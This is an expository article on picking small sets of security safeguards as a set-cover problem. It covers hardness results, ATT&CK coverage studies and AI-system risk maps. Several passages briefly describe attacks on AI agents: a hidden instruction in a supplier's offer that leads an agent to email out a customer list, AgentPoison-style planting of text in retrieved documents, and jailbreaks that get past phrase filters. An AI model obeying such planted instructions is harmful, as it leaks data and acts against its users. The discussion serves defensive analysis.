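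Feige proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for choosing a fixed number k of safeguards can guarantee a share of the best possible coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e (about 63%) by any constant margin. Kar, Saha and Sahu (2026), in *Parameterized Approximation for Minimizing Uncovered Elements and Unsatisfied Constraints*, cite a later result that rests on a stronger assumption about hard problems. Under that assumption, a method that beats 63% on every map needs a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to k, as it does when a computer tries every core of size k.

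*Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) showed that, for every ε above zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee a full cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest possible size, where n is the number of techniques. Feige had earlier proved the same threshold under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Since the greedy factor is at most 1 + ln n, the greedy rule is about as good as a fast general-purpose method can be.

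Maps with a special structure allow better guarantees. If each technique has at most f safeguards, an even simpler procedure produces a core at most f times as large as the optimum. It picks any uncovered technique, adds *all* the safeguards that address it, and repeats until every technique is covered. Each technique is uncovered when picked, so no two picked techniques share a safeguard, and the optimum must contain a separate safeguard for each. The procedure adds at most f safeguards for each picked technique, which gives the bound.

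Every technique in the fourteen-technique example has exactly two safeguards, so f is 2. Starting with a1, the procedure adds P and X. It might then pick b5 and add Q and Y, which completes the cover with four safeguards, twice the optimum. X and Y are now redundant, and dropping them leaves P and Q. With that last step, the cruder method finds the optimum, which greedy misses in this example. Its guarantee is weaker where several safeguards address the same technique, because f is then large.

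Dinur, Guruswami and colleagues (2003) proved in *A New Multilayered PCP and the Hardness of Hypergraph Vertex Cover* that getting below f − 1 by any constant margin is NP-hard when f is at least 3. This left open whether a fast method could guarantee a factor between f − 1 and f. Khot and Regev showed in *Vertex Cover Might be Hard to Approximate to within 2−ε* that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee any constant factor below f.

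Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles in which many variables each need a label. Every constraint links two variables, and the label of one fixes the label that the other must have. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some labelling satisfies nearly all the constraints from puzzles in which every labelling fails nearly all of them. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof produced by its AI models, with a certificate that the proof checker Lean can verify. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof as one of 372 results that the company released that day. Given this proof, the factor f is the best that a fast method can guarantee on maps of this kind.

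### No guarantee on the residue

All the guarantees for a fixed number of safeguards are about what the core covers. Someone worried about the uncovered techniques would prefer a guarantee about those, for example that the uncovered set is never more than twice as large as the smallest possible with that number of safeguards.

A guarantee on coverage does not imply a similar guarantee on residue, even though the core with the highest coverage also has the smallest residue. Suppose a map has 1,000 techniques and the best core of a given size covers 990. A method that guarantees 63.2% of the best coverage will cover at least 626, which could leave 374 uncovered when only 10 had to be. In the fourteen-technique example with two safeguards, greedy reaches 86% of the best coverage but leaves two techniques uncovered, while the optimum leaves none. Greedy's residue therefore can't be bounded by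 a fixed multiple of the smallest possible residue.

Kar and colleagues study how to choose k safeguards to minimise the weight of what stays uncovered. They give a short argument, already familiar to specialists, that no efficient method can guarantee a residue within any factor of the smallest possible, unless P = NP. A fast method whose residue was never more than a million times the smallest possible would have to find a full cover whenever k safeguards can provide one, because the smallest residue is then zero and a million times zero is zero. When no k safeguards cover everything, the method would leave something uncovered. Checking whether its residue is empty would therefore settle whether k safeguards can cover the whole map, which is an NP-hard question. The same argument holds for any other factor.

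Kar and colleagues point out that their proofs only separate a residue of zero from a positive one. Most real maps contain techniques that no safeguard addresses, so their smallest residue is never zero. However, a small change to the argument extends the result to maps with a small positive residue. The change is to add one technique that no safeguard addresses, with a weight of one two-millionth, and to give every other technique a weight of 1. If k safeguards can cover all the others, the smallest weighted residue is one two-millionth, and a method accurate to a factor of a million must leave at most 1/2. That method must therefore cover every technique of weight 1, which no fast method can reliably do.

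When even the best core covers little, a guarantee about coverage is more informative than one about the residue. If the best core covers only 100 of 1,000 techniques, it leaves 900 uncovered, and an organisation that adopts nothing leaves 1,000, only about 11% more. A residue guarantee would matter when the best core covers nearly everything, which is the kind of core people recommend.

Overlap between safeguards makes the residue hard to control. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) measures overlap by the *curvature* c, the largest share of its stand-alone value that any safeguard loses once all the others are in place. Methods that learn about the map only by testing a reasonable number of cores can guarantee, at best, a factor of 1 + c/((1 − c)e) for a quantity like the residue. That factor is 1.4 at c = 0.5, 4.3 at c = 0.9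 and 37 at c = 0.99, and it grows without bound as c approaches 1. One fully redundant safeguard anywhere in a map is enough to make c equal to 1, and in the fourteen-technique example each of the five safeguards is redundant once the other four are in place.

One way round the obstacle is to let the core grow until it reaches a fixed coverage target. Covering at least 95% means leaving at most 5% uncovered, so the bound of k · ln(1/ε) does limit the residue if an organisation is willing to adopt 15 safeguards when five might have been enough. The other way applies to maps where the number of safeguards per technique has a fixed limit. Kar and colleagues report that on these maps a slower method can match any coverage that k safeguards reach by using at most k + 1.

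The other is to use that same structure with k fixed. Suppose the current residue is more than 1 + ε times the smallest possible. Then some safeguard in the optimum must address at least ε/(k(1 + ε)) of the uncovered weight. If each technique has at most f safeguards, fewer than f·k(1 + ε)/ε safeguards can have a share that large, and a program can try each of them in turn. This gets within any chosen percentage of the smallest residue, but there can be many candidates to try. For f = 3, k = 5 and a margin of 10%, there may be up to 165 at each of five steps. ATLAS has only 37 safeguards, so it is quicker to check every core.

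### Small maps have exact answers

These hardness results describe how the amount of computation grows as maps get larger, and they have little bearing on a table with a few dozen rows. A computer can check every core of five from ATLAS and find the one with the smallest residue, weighted or not, as easily as the one with the highest coverage. An integer-programming solver can do the same for larger cores.

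Even if an exact solver runs out of time, it can limit how much better any other core within the same budget could be, which the general theorems cannot do. Khorasanian (2026), in *CAGE*, compared quick methods with an exact solver on a table of 313 software tests and the 1,115 lines of code they exercise. The budgets were shares of the time needed to run all the tests.

| Budget | Best quick method | Solver | Proven upper limit |
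|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,036 lines | 1,039 | 1,069 |
| 10% | 1,085 | 1,086 | 1,086 |
| 20% | 1,115 | 1,115 | 1,115 |
| 40% | 1,115 | 1,115 | 1,115 |

The quick methods were greedy rules with varying amounts of further searching. At the 5% budget, the simplest one covered 1,034 lines, within 3.3% of the upper limit, and left 81 uncovered. The smallest possible number of uncovered lines is uncertain, but it lies between 46, the fewest the upper limit allows, and 76, the solver's best result. At the 10% budget, the solver proved that the minimum was 29, and the best quick method left 30. These results come from software tests, so they are evidence about the methods but not about how safeguards overlap.

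The threat-intelligence study was even smaller, with only 256 possible sets of sources. Emeksiz and colleagues remark that at this scale they know greedy's choices were optimal from their exhaustive search rather than from the 63% theorem.

Greedy's error in that study was therefore zero, but the map of which sources covered which attacks was much less certain. Before adjudication, the study's two verifiers agreed on 84.5% of the 251 outcomes they reviewed. Of the 161 links between sources and incidents, 32 met only the looser of the study's criteria, such as a match in the attackers' general methods. Keeping only the strict links reduced the coverage of the top source, vendor research, from 42 attacks to 36. Leaving out anything a source published after the attack instead reduced it to 40, and the eight classes together then covered only 52 of the 54 attacks. The data also included an attack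 only if some public source had given a sign of it by the day it happened, so the original 100% coverage excludes attacks that had no such sign.

The choice of attacks also affected the result. For healthcare alone, the greedy rule's second pick was the class with the US cybersecurity agency's advisories and list of exploited flaws, rather than US-CERT alerts, which came second overall. Much of the result also depended on vendor research, since the other seven classes together covered only 38 attacks.

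An exact solver treats every entry in the map as correct. Suppose that in the fourteen-technique example someone recorded the link between P and a7 by mistake, and only Z addresses a7. The solver still recommends P and Q, and an organisation that adopts them leaves a7 uncovered while believing it has covered everything. On the corrected map, the smallest full cover has three safeguards, so the greedy rule's choice of X, Y and Z is as small as possible.

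## What small cores have covered in conventional security

In 2022, Rahman and Williams looked for a core of safeguards in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue. Their paper, *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, uses a map by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense to link 298 safeguards to the 188 techniques that ATT&CK then listed for enterprise networks. They could also measure coverage of the techniques that real adversaries have used, because ATT&CK records these for 125 criminal groups and 544 pieces of malware.

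### Twenty safeguards out of 298

Only 101 of the 298 safeguards address any technique in the map, and half of those address six or fewer techniques. The map has no safeguard for 53 techniques (28%), which leaves 135 that a core could cover. Rahman and Williams recommend that organisations with no safeguards in place start with 20, including account management, secure configuration, malware protection and system monitoring. In the table, "adversary" means one criminal group or one piece of malware.

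| Safeguards adopted | Techniques covered, of 188 | Average share of an adversary's techniques |
|---|---|---|
| System monitoring alone | 120 | 71% |
| The recommended 20 | 134 | 72% |
| The other 81 that address anything | 111 | 54% |
| All 101 | 135 | about 73% |

For 98% of the adversaries, the 20 also address at least one technique. That is easy to achieve because one technique out of dozens is enough, and system monitoring alone does equally well.

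Rahman and Williams found the 20 safeguards by clustering. They scored all 101 safeguards on six measures, such as the number of techniques each one addresses and the number of alternatives to it, and used a standard algorithm to split them into two groups. Most of the measures rise with the number of techniques, and the smaller group was exactly the 20 safeguards that address the most techniques. The clustering therefore gave the same result as ranking the safeguards by that number, and it also ignored overlap between them.

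Set cover would have given a smaller core. System monitoring covers all but 15 of the 135 coverable techniques. Even if each of those 15 needed its own safeguard, 16 safeguards would cover all 135, while the recommended 20 miss one.

After monitoring, the other 19 recommended safeguards cover 14 more techniques and about one more percentage point of an average adversary's repertoire. An organisation would still be mistaken to adopt monitoring alone on the basis of these figures, because here too a link between a safeguard and a technique may mean that the safeguard helps only partly or only detects the technique. For example, 35 safeguards address the theft of unsecured credentials, and Rahman and Williams conclude that neither monitoring nor access control would stop it alone.

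The 53 techniques without a safeguard are mostly of two kinds. Nineteen are ways of surveying a system from inside, such as listing its files or the programs running on it. Another 16 are preparations attackers make before they reach the victim's network, when the victim can do little about them. Every technique for getting in, running code, stealing credentials or getting data out has at least one safeguard.

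Some of the gaps are in heavily used techniques. Rahman and Williams ranked techniques by estimated risk, which is the number of adversaries using a technique multiplied by a rough measure of its severity. Four of the top ten have no safeguard, and all four are surveying techniques. The most common of them, collecting information about the system, appears in the records of 42% of the adversaries. Surveying does little damage by itself, so an organisation may be able to tolerate this gap if it can stop the steps that follow. System monitoring, malware protection, a baseline configuration and secure configuration settings each address all six of the other techniques.

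The gap is also partly due to how the Center built its map. Its analysts started from MITRE's advice on each technique and looked for safeguards that matched it. Where MITRE had given no advice on prevention, the analysts had little to match safeguards to, even if a monitoring system could in practice detect the attacker looking around.

### A starter kit for the software supply chain

A second group of researchers started from attacks that had happened. Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, studied three attacks on the software supply chain, the outside code and tools that go into a finished program:

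- At SolarWinds, attackers slipped malicious code into the process that built the company's Orion software, and thousands of customers installed the result.
- Log4j, a widely used logging library, contained an accidental flaw, which attackers exploited on a large scale from December 2021.
- At XZ Utils, a compression tool, an attacker spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust and then planted a backdoor. A Microsoft developer found it in March 2024, before anyone had exploited it, because the tool was performing badly.

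The researchers read 106 reports on these attacks and identified 114 ATT&CK techniques, more than half of the catalogue at the time. SolarWinds alone accounted for 94. Only 12 techniques appeared in all three attacks.

For safeguards, they used a list of 73 tasks that combines ten published frameworks for supply-chain security. No mapping between the tasks and ATT&CK existed, so they made one using four separate methods. They followed chains of existing mappings, asked a language model about each pair of task and attack technique, matched the tasks to MITRE's own safeguards, and collected the recommendations in the 106 reports. They kept a link only if at least three methods produced it.

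A task's score is the number of attacks in which it would help, multiplied by the number of techniques it addresses. Multi-factor authentication, for instance, would help in two attacks and addresses two techniques, so it scores four. Hamer and colleagues call the ten highest-scoring tasks a starter kit.

Unlike plain coverage, the score rewards a task that helps in several different attacks, but it still ranks tasks without accounting for overlap between them. A later version of the map shows how much this overlap matters. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues published the map separately in *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) and extended it in August 2026 to cover 136 of ATT&CK's 203 techniques. The last column below counts how many techniques in the extended map each starter-kit task adds to those covered by the tasks above it.

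| Task in the starter kit | Score | New techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 90 | 54 |
| System monitoring | 87 | 36 |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 75 | 24 |
| Monitoring changes to configuration | 33 | 3 |
| Automated scanning of each environment | 27 | 3 |
| Updating dependencies | 18 | 0 |
| Security review of designs | 18 | 5 |
| Controlling information flows | 15 | 1 |
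| Protecting stored information | 12 | 3 |
| Fixing vulnerabilities in order of risk | 12 | 0 |

The ten tasks cover 129 of the 136 techniques. The greedy rule would start with the same three tasks in a different order (system monitoring, boundary protection and role-based access control), which cover 114. It reaches 134 with ten tasks and all 136 with 12. No smaller set covers everything, because ten of the 12 are each the only task listed for at least one technique, and no single task covers everything those ten miss. Three tasks therefore cover 84% of the techniques, and covering the remaining 16% takes nine more.

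By this count, updating dependencies adds nothing once the top three tasks are in place, because they already address every technique that updates address. But fixing the Log4j flaw required an update. A firewall may block some attempts to exploit the flaw and monitoring may reveal others, but the flaw stays in the program until somebody installs a corrected version. Apache's first correction was incomplete, so users had to update more than once. The greedy rule would drop updates, even though they remove the flaw itself, because its map gives the same 1 to removing a flaw and to watching for people who exploit it. In this case the ranking produced the more sensible core, although it doesn't account for overlap.

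### Tasks missing from every framework

Hamer and colleagues also found three needed tasks that were missing from the 73 in the ten frameworks. The first is to support the open-source projects an organisation depends on, for example with money or paid staff. The second is to run automated scanning tools in each of the organisation's environments, from development to deployment. The third is to arrange partnerships for responding to attacks.

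Scanning then came fifth in the starter kit, so one of the ten most valuable tasks by the researchers' score was absent from all the published advice. In the extended map, scanning is the only task that addresses three of the techniques, including hiding files and other traces. Any core chosen from the original list would have left those three uncovered, and its coverage figure would not have shown that a remedy existed.

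The other two missing tasks add nothing to coverage, because other tasks address the same techniques. Yet the XZ Utils attackers got in by pressuring a single maintainer for months, using several false identities, until he accepted help. Better support for the project might have made this harder. Hamer and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours technical tasks and misses those that support a security programme as a whole.

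Each framework alone covered far fewer of the useful tasks than all of them combined. Depending on the attack, the most complete framework, a NIST guide to supply-chain risk, included between 68% and 71% of the useful tasks. SLSA, an industry framework that deliberately focuses on how software is built, included between 7% and 9%. Another prominent NIST framework, for secure software development, included none of the starter kit's top five tasks.

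### Cores that organisations already use

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of 153 safeguards for organisations of all sizes. Its users kept asking what to do first, so CIS sorted the safeguards into three groups by cost and difficulty. The basic group is much smaller than the full catalogue but still contains 56 safeguards.

CIS then used ATT&CK to check how much the basic group covers, in a study called the Community Defense Model. In the study's second version, CIS reports that the basic group defends against 74% of all ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques, and the full catalogue against 86%. The remaining 97 safeguards therefore add 12 percentage points. For techniques seen in the five most common types of attack, the figures are 77% and 91%. The basic group's coverage by attack type ranges from 77% for malware to 86% for web-application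 hacking and for misuse by insiders (CIS, 2021).

These figures are good for a group that CIS chose for low cost rather than coverage. They suggest that cheap safeguards are often broad ones too. However, CIS was assessing its own product, and "defends against" means only that its analysts linked a safeguard to a technique. In the first version of the model, described in CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model*, the basic group covered only about 62%.

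Some of the safeguards in a basic group earn their place without covering anything. An article in CIS's own words, Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, points out that an inventory of an organisation's equipment may link to no technique, although other safeguards depend on it. A security team cannot patch a server it has forgotten about. The greedy rule would never select such an inventory, because its gain is zero at every step. (The map that Rahman and Williams used does link the inventory safeguard in SP 800-53 to techniques, 42 of them, so even this depends on who drew the map.)

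CIS has announced a third version of the model for 2026. The main addition, according to CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), is showing the stage of an attack at which each safeguard stops the attacker.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, based its core of safeguards on security incidents. The Essential Eight, introduced in 2017, consists of allowing only approved programs to run, patching applications, patching operating systems, restricting administrators' privileges, requiring multi-factor authentication, restricting Microsoft Office macros, hardening applications such as web browsers, and making regular backups. The first four come from the older Top Four list. The agency judged that those four, adopted together, would have mitigated at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to.

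The 85% is a share of intrusions, while the figures from CIS and from Rahman and Williams are based on techniques. The 85% therefore weights each technique by how often attackers used it in the agency's cases, which makes it a better guide to what a core would do for an ordinary organisation. But it is a judgement made after the event, about cases serious enough to reach a national agency. Nobody ran a controlled trial comparing break-ins at organisations with and without the four measures.

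Two of the eight are for patching and none is for system monitoring, although the agency's detailed requirements include some logging. The maps give almost the opposite result, with monitoring at or near the top of both studies and software updates adding nothing to the supply-chain core. This is partly because monitoring helps against a great many techniques, while patching prevents fewer, including some that attackers use to get in.

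### Why start with a core at all

One argument for a core is that attackers use some techniques far more than others. If so, a core that covers the common techniques will stop or hinder more attacks than its share of the catalogue suggests. Rahman and Williams's estimates are very uneven. The riskiest technique, running commands through a system's built-in interpreter, scores 0.52, while three quarters of all techniques score 0.08 or less.

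MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has collected much more data, from security companies and other organisations that report the techniques they detect. Its *Key Results* cover about 1.6 million sightings between August 2021 and September 2023. The sightings include 173 of the 201 techniques then in the catalogue, or 86%. Attackers evidently use most of the catalogue somewhere, so a defender cannot dismiss the techniques outside a small core as theoretical.

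Other collections cover fewer techniques. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques did not appear in any of 22 major industry sources. The two results are compatible if many techniques are rare. A repository of 1.6 million events will include techniques that were used only a handful of times, while an industry report may leave them out.

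*Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0* (2024), from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists the fifteen most frequent techniques, which allow a rough test of a very small core. In the extended supply-chain map, system monitoring, boundary protection and role-based access control together address 13 of these 15 techniques (87%), compared with 114 of all 203 (56%). The core misses two of the fifteen. Addressing the first, hiding files and other traces, requires the scanning task that every framework lacked. No task in the map addresses the second, spreading through removable media such as USB sticks.

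This test makes the core look somewhat better than it is. The researchers who extended the map added only techniques they had found in the three big attacks, and techniques used in big attacks are likely to be common ones. Measuring how often each technique is used is also difficult. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that its data contain only events that somebody detected, and that software labelled most of them without a person checking. If an attacker logs in with a stolen account and runs a script, one analyst may record the stolen account and another the script. A technique that nobody can detect would not appear in the data at all, so sightings are an awkward basis for judging whether monitoring works.

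The other argument for a core is that many organisations have very few safeguards. Rahman and Williams cite a survey by BullGuard, which sold security software, in which 43% of small and medium-sized businesses in the United States and Britain had no protection on their devices. They also cite the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in which the attackers logged in to its remote-access system with a leaked password. For a business with so few safeguards, the difference between covering 85% and 95% of a catalogue hardly matters yet. It needs to know which safeguard to adopt first, and all of the studies give usable answers.

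Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still considers many of its long-standing practices critical for defending against hackers who are adopting AI agents.

### Coverage on a map is not measured prevention

The coverage figures in these studies count links that somebody judged plausible, not attacks that were seen to fail, and the judgements vary a good deal. When Hamer and colleagues compared their four mapping methods, agreement was 0.1 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The methods proposed 4,458 different links, of which only 251 had the support of three methods.

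People working from the same definitions agreed much more closely. For the 2026 extension, two researchers independently assessed 437 of the rejected links, with an agreement of 0.85. After a third researcher settled the remaining differences, the three accepted 79 links. This raised the share of ATT&CK techniques with at least one task from 46% to 67% without making any organisation safer.

The additions included all four of the risky surveying techniques for which Rahman and Williams had found no safeguard. The new map links each of them to system monitoring. The two maps use different lists of safeguards, so the new one doesn't correct the older one, but the older gap now seems partly due to incomplete records. It may also come from different definitions of addressing a technique. Monitoring can reveal an attacker who is listing files, but whether that counts as addressing the technique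 depends on what the defender does next.

The list of techniques that a core has to cover can also be wrong. Reading reports by hand is slow, so *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated methods on 90 of the reports about SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. The best method found enough techniques to recover 77.1% of the safeguards identified through a careful human reading. Combining several reports on one attack helped, but for most methods the benefit levelled off after five to fifteen reports. The test used a small language model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

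Even a correct link describes a safeguard in general, not as a particular organisation has installed it. Rahman and Williams give the example of a company that monitors its desktop computers but not its mobile devices. Its map shows a 1 for monitoring against malicious commands, but an attacker can still run them on a phone.

A simulated attack tests the defences an organisation actually has. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that two of CISA's simulated attacks went very differently. A map cannot predict such a difference between two organisations that have adopted the same safeguards, because it represents both with the same ones and zeros.

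## What the maps for AI systems show

Apart from ATLAS, some maps for AI systems are short tables from a single company, and others collect hundreds of attacks from the research literature. They lead to cores of very different sizes, partly because they divide up attacks and safeguards differently. They also vary in how much evidence supports each link.

### The greedy rule on Google's map

Google's *Controls*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, lists 24 safeguards for organisations that build or use AI. For 16 of them, it names particular risks that the safeguard can address, 15 risks in all. These risks take the place of techniques here.

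| Safeguard | Risks it addresses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and testing | Model evasion, prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data, insecure model output | 5 |
| Secure-by-default tooling | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model exfiltration, model deployment tampering | 4 |
| Output validation | Prompt injection, rogue actions, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data | 4 |
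| Model and data inventory | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model exfiltration | 3 |
| Model and data access controls | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model exfiltration | 3 |
| Agent permissions | Insecure integrated system, sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions | 3 |
| Model and data integrity | Data poisoning, model source tampering | 2 |
| Training data management | Inferred sensitive data, unauthorised training data | 2 |
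| Training data sanitisation | Data poisoning, unauthorised training data | 2 |
| User data management | Sensitive data disclosure, excessive data handling | 2 |
| User transparency and controls | Sensitive data disclosure, excessive data handling | 2 |
| Application access management | Denial of service, model reverse engineering | 2 |
| Agent user control | Sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions | 2 |
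| Agent observability | Sensitive data disclosure, rogue actions | 2 |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Sensitive data disclosure | 1 |
| Input validation | Prompt injection | 1 |

Google marks seven of the other eight safeguards as applying to all risks: red teaming, vulnerability management, threat detection, incident response, internal policies and education, product governance, and risk governance. If each of them had a 1 in every column, the greedy rule would stop after one pick. That pick could be risk governance, which means keeping track of the risk that remains, and coverage would be 100%. The calculation below therefore leaves these seven out and assumes that the organisation adopts them anyway. It also leaves out user education, because Google says only that the risks it addresses will vary.

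The links are Google's but the calculation is not: the picks come from applying the greedy rule to the table by hand.

| Step | Safeguard added | New risks | Covered so far | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial training and testing | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 10 risks |
| 2 | Secure-by-default tooling | 4 | 9 (60%) | 6 risks |
| 3 | Application access management | 2 | 11 (73%) | Rogue actions, insecure integrated system, unauthorised training data, excessive data handling |
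| 4 | Agent permissions | 2 | 13 (87%) | Unauthorised training data, excessive data handling |
| 5 | Training data management | 1 | 14 (93%) | Excessive data handling |
| 6 | User data management | 1 | 15 (100%) | None |

Steps 3 and 4 could come in either order, and so could steps 5 and 6. Training data sanitisation would work as well as training data management at step 5, and user transparency would work as well as user data management at step 6.

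Covering all 15 risks takes at least six safeguards. Six of the risks are each addressed by only one safeguard, so any full cover must include the first four greedy picks. Those four leave two risks, and no single safeguard addresses both. At every smaller size, the greedy core also covers at least as many risks as any other core. The six safeguards that each address the most risks would together cover only 11 of the 15. Two of those six, the model inventory and the access controls, address only risks that secure-by-default tooling already addresses.

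With a target of 85%, the organisation would stop after four safeguards. This would leave two risks uncovered: that the developer trains on data without permission, and that the application handles users' data in ways they did not agree to. A security team might leave these for later, but a company that handles medical records probably would not.

The safeguards missing from the core are more worrying than the risks it leaves uncovered. Even the full core of six has no filter on the model's inputs or outputs, no requirement that users approve an agent's actions, and no log of what the agent did. One example of the danger is the hidden line in the supplier's offer that tells an agent to email out the customer list. On this map, adversarial training covers prompt injection and agent permissions cover rogue actions. User approval, which MITRE recommends for this kind of attack, has a gain of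 zero by step 5. If the training fails and the agent needs permission to send email for its normal work, nothing in the core would stop the message.

Google also states who can implement each safeguard. A company that uses another firm's model and doesn't store the model itself can adopt nine of the 16. Those nine address ten risks, and four of them are enough to cover all ten. The company depends on the provider to address the other five risks (unauthorised training data, data poisoning, and the theft or tampering risks to the model), so it can cover at most 67% of the risks itself.

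The table has columns only for risks named in at least one safeguard. A risk with no safeguard would not appear in it, so the 100% at step 6 does not mean that every risk is covered.

### How many links have evidence behind them

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review of attacks on AI agents, grades its links by strength, which Google does not. The review screened 186 research papers, security advisories and incident reports from before a July 2026 cutoff, and kept 98. From these it extracted 284 distinct attacks, 452 safeguards and 660 links. It recorded a link only where a source explicitly connected the safeguard to the attack or an experiment tested one against the other.

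The sources had tested only 278 of the 660 links. Truong-Le and colleagues graded a tested link as strong if the safeguard left little of the attack's success, partial if it helped but left important gaps, and limited if its protection was weak, indirect or brittle. They found 32 strong links, 107 partial and 139 limited.

With these grades, we can examine how coverage would change if a 1 were defined more strictly. Each link connects a safeguard to one attack, so the number of attacks covered cannot exceed the number of links.

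| What counts as a 1 | Links | Share of all links | Most attacks that could be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded link | 660 | 100% | 284 of 284 |
| A tested link | 278 | 42% | 278 (98%) |
| A strong or partial link | 139 | 21% | 139 (49%) |
| A strong link | 32 | 4.8% | 32 (11%) |

An organisation that adopted all 452 safeguards would have strong, tested protection against at most 32 of the 284 attacks. The true number is lower if any attack has two strong links. The other 252 attacks might still fail, because nobody has tested most of the links and some of those safeguards may work well. But if a table records coverage only as ones and zeros, most of the ones stand for proposals or weak results.

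In the AgentPoison attack, for example, someone plants text in the documents an agent searches, and the text changes the agent's behaviour when a matching question retrieves it. Truong-Le and colleagues record tests of two safeguards against it, a filter for text that looks statistically unusual and rewording the question before the search. Both gave only limited protection, but on a yes-or-no map either would be enough for AgentPoison to count as covered.

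Testing also leaves some questions open, as a small experiment shows. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran an automated scanner against simulated AI services with different defences. The scanner used 17 attack templates from five categories in a well-known list of risks by OWASP, a software security non-profit. It recorded 40 successes against a service with no defences, 25 against one with a filter that refused known attack phrases, and six against one that instead had usage limits, such as a cap of five requests per second.

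Based on those results, the greedy rule would pick usage limits first, because they cleared four of the five categories. But that service had no filter against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), and its design let them through. Maiorano attributes the result for leaked data to the rate limit, which ended the scanner's sequence of requests before it reached the leak. A more patient attacker might send requests more slowly. The phrase filter blocked fewer attacks after a language model had reworded them.

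The counts in the larger review also depend on judgement. Two people coded the sources independently, and a resolver then settled their differences. When both had recorded the same attack, they put it in the same one of eight classes 79% of the time, which is an agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.41 on whether a safeguard prevents, detects, contains, corrects or recovers, and 0.37 on which part of the system it protects. Truong-Le and colleagues do not include the strength of a link among the main fields for which they report agreement, so it is hard to know how reliable the figures of 32, 107 and 139 are.

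They also warn that their frequencies reflect what researchers write about, not how common or severe the attacks are. Attacks through an agent's tools are the largest class, at 70 of the 284, but this may only mean that researchers have described many variants, since several attacks can come from one paper. The same bias affects the 452 safeguards. More than half are preventive, while only 14 repair a compromised system and only two help with recovery afterwards. A core drawn from this list would probably contain nothing for use after a successful attack. Google's map includes incident response, but it is one of the safeguards marked "All", which the greedy calculation leaves out.

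### How the catalogue is cut

The 452 safeguards in the review have 660 links to attacks, or about 1.5 each. At that average, covering all 284 attacks would take at least 195 safeguards, even with no overlap. A few broad safeguards could reduce the number. But if every safeguard has at least one link, only 208 links are left for the broader ones, and full cover still takes at least 76 safeguards, compared with six in Google's map.

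Much of this gap comes from how the two catalogues divide up the same risks, although agents do face many different attacks. Google has one column for prompt injection, while Truong-Le and colleagues list 57 attacks in their class for prompt injection and the hijacking of an agent's actions. An average safeguard on Google's map addresses 2.5 of 15 risks, or 17%, while an average safeguard in the review addresses about 0.5% of the attacks.

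The fourteen-technique example isolates the effect. Suppose the catalogue lists only P and Q, which together cover all 14 techniques. Another author might describe the same work as 14 narrow safeguards, one for each technique. Any core of two would then cover 14% of the techniques instead of 100%, although full protection would take the same work as before.

Dividing the columns differently can be more misleading. Suppose an author merges a1 to a7 into one technique, A, and b1 to b7 into another, B. Safeguard Z addresses only a7 and b7, but on the merged map it has a 1 for both A and B. Z alone therefore covers 100% of the merged map but only 14% of the original. Broad columns make a small core look good because they hide the gaps inside each column, as happened with sub-techniques in ATLAS.

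Catalogue authors disagree about where one entry ends and the next begins, even when they follow the same rules. The two coders in the agent review worked from the same 98 sources, but one recorded 412 safeguards and the other 218, with 172 in common. Their totals for attacks were closer (280 and 251), but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. The "best ten safeguards" from the shorter safeguard list could therefore involve much more work than the best ten from the longer one.

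A budget in money or staff time helps with part of this problem. If an author splits P into seven parts, the money or time P needs is split among them, so the organisation can still put roughly the same protection in place. A limit on the *number* of safeguards doesn't adjust for the split. A budget also doesn't help with merged columns, because the map no longer shows what stays open.

For the same reason, the number of safeguards from Google's map (six) can't be meaningfully compared with the number that Rahman and Williams recommended for conventional systems (20). Six broad programmes may take longer to put in place than 20 specific settings.

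### A company that chose its practices greedily

Staff at the travel company Booking.com used the greedy rule to choose practices for building machine-learning systems (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023, *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems*). They focused on software quality rather than attacks, so the columns of their map are 29 aspects of quality, such as accuracy, fairness and how easy the system is to monitor. They also graded the links between practices and aspects and let weak contributions add up, which is unusual.

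Thirteen practitioners scored 41 in-house practices against each aspect, from 0 for irrelevant to 4 for a practice that fully addresses it. The team then converted scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2, 6 and 24 points. An aspect counts as covered when its points reach 24. One practice that fully addresses it is enough, as are four that contribute strongly (a score of 3) or 12 that contribute (a score of 2).

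In their notation, u(p, c) is the number of points that practice p gives to aspect c, w(c) is the importance of that aspect, and k is the threshold of 24. The aim is to choose a set X of at most B practices that maximises

f(X) = Σ over all c of w(c) · min(k, Σ over p in X of u(p, c))

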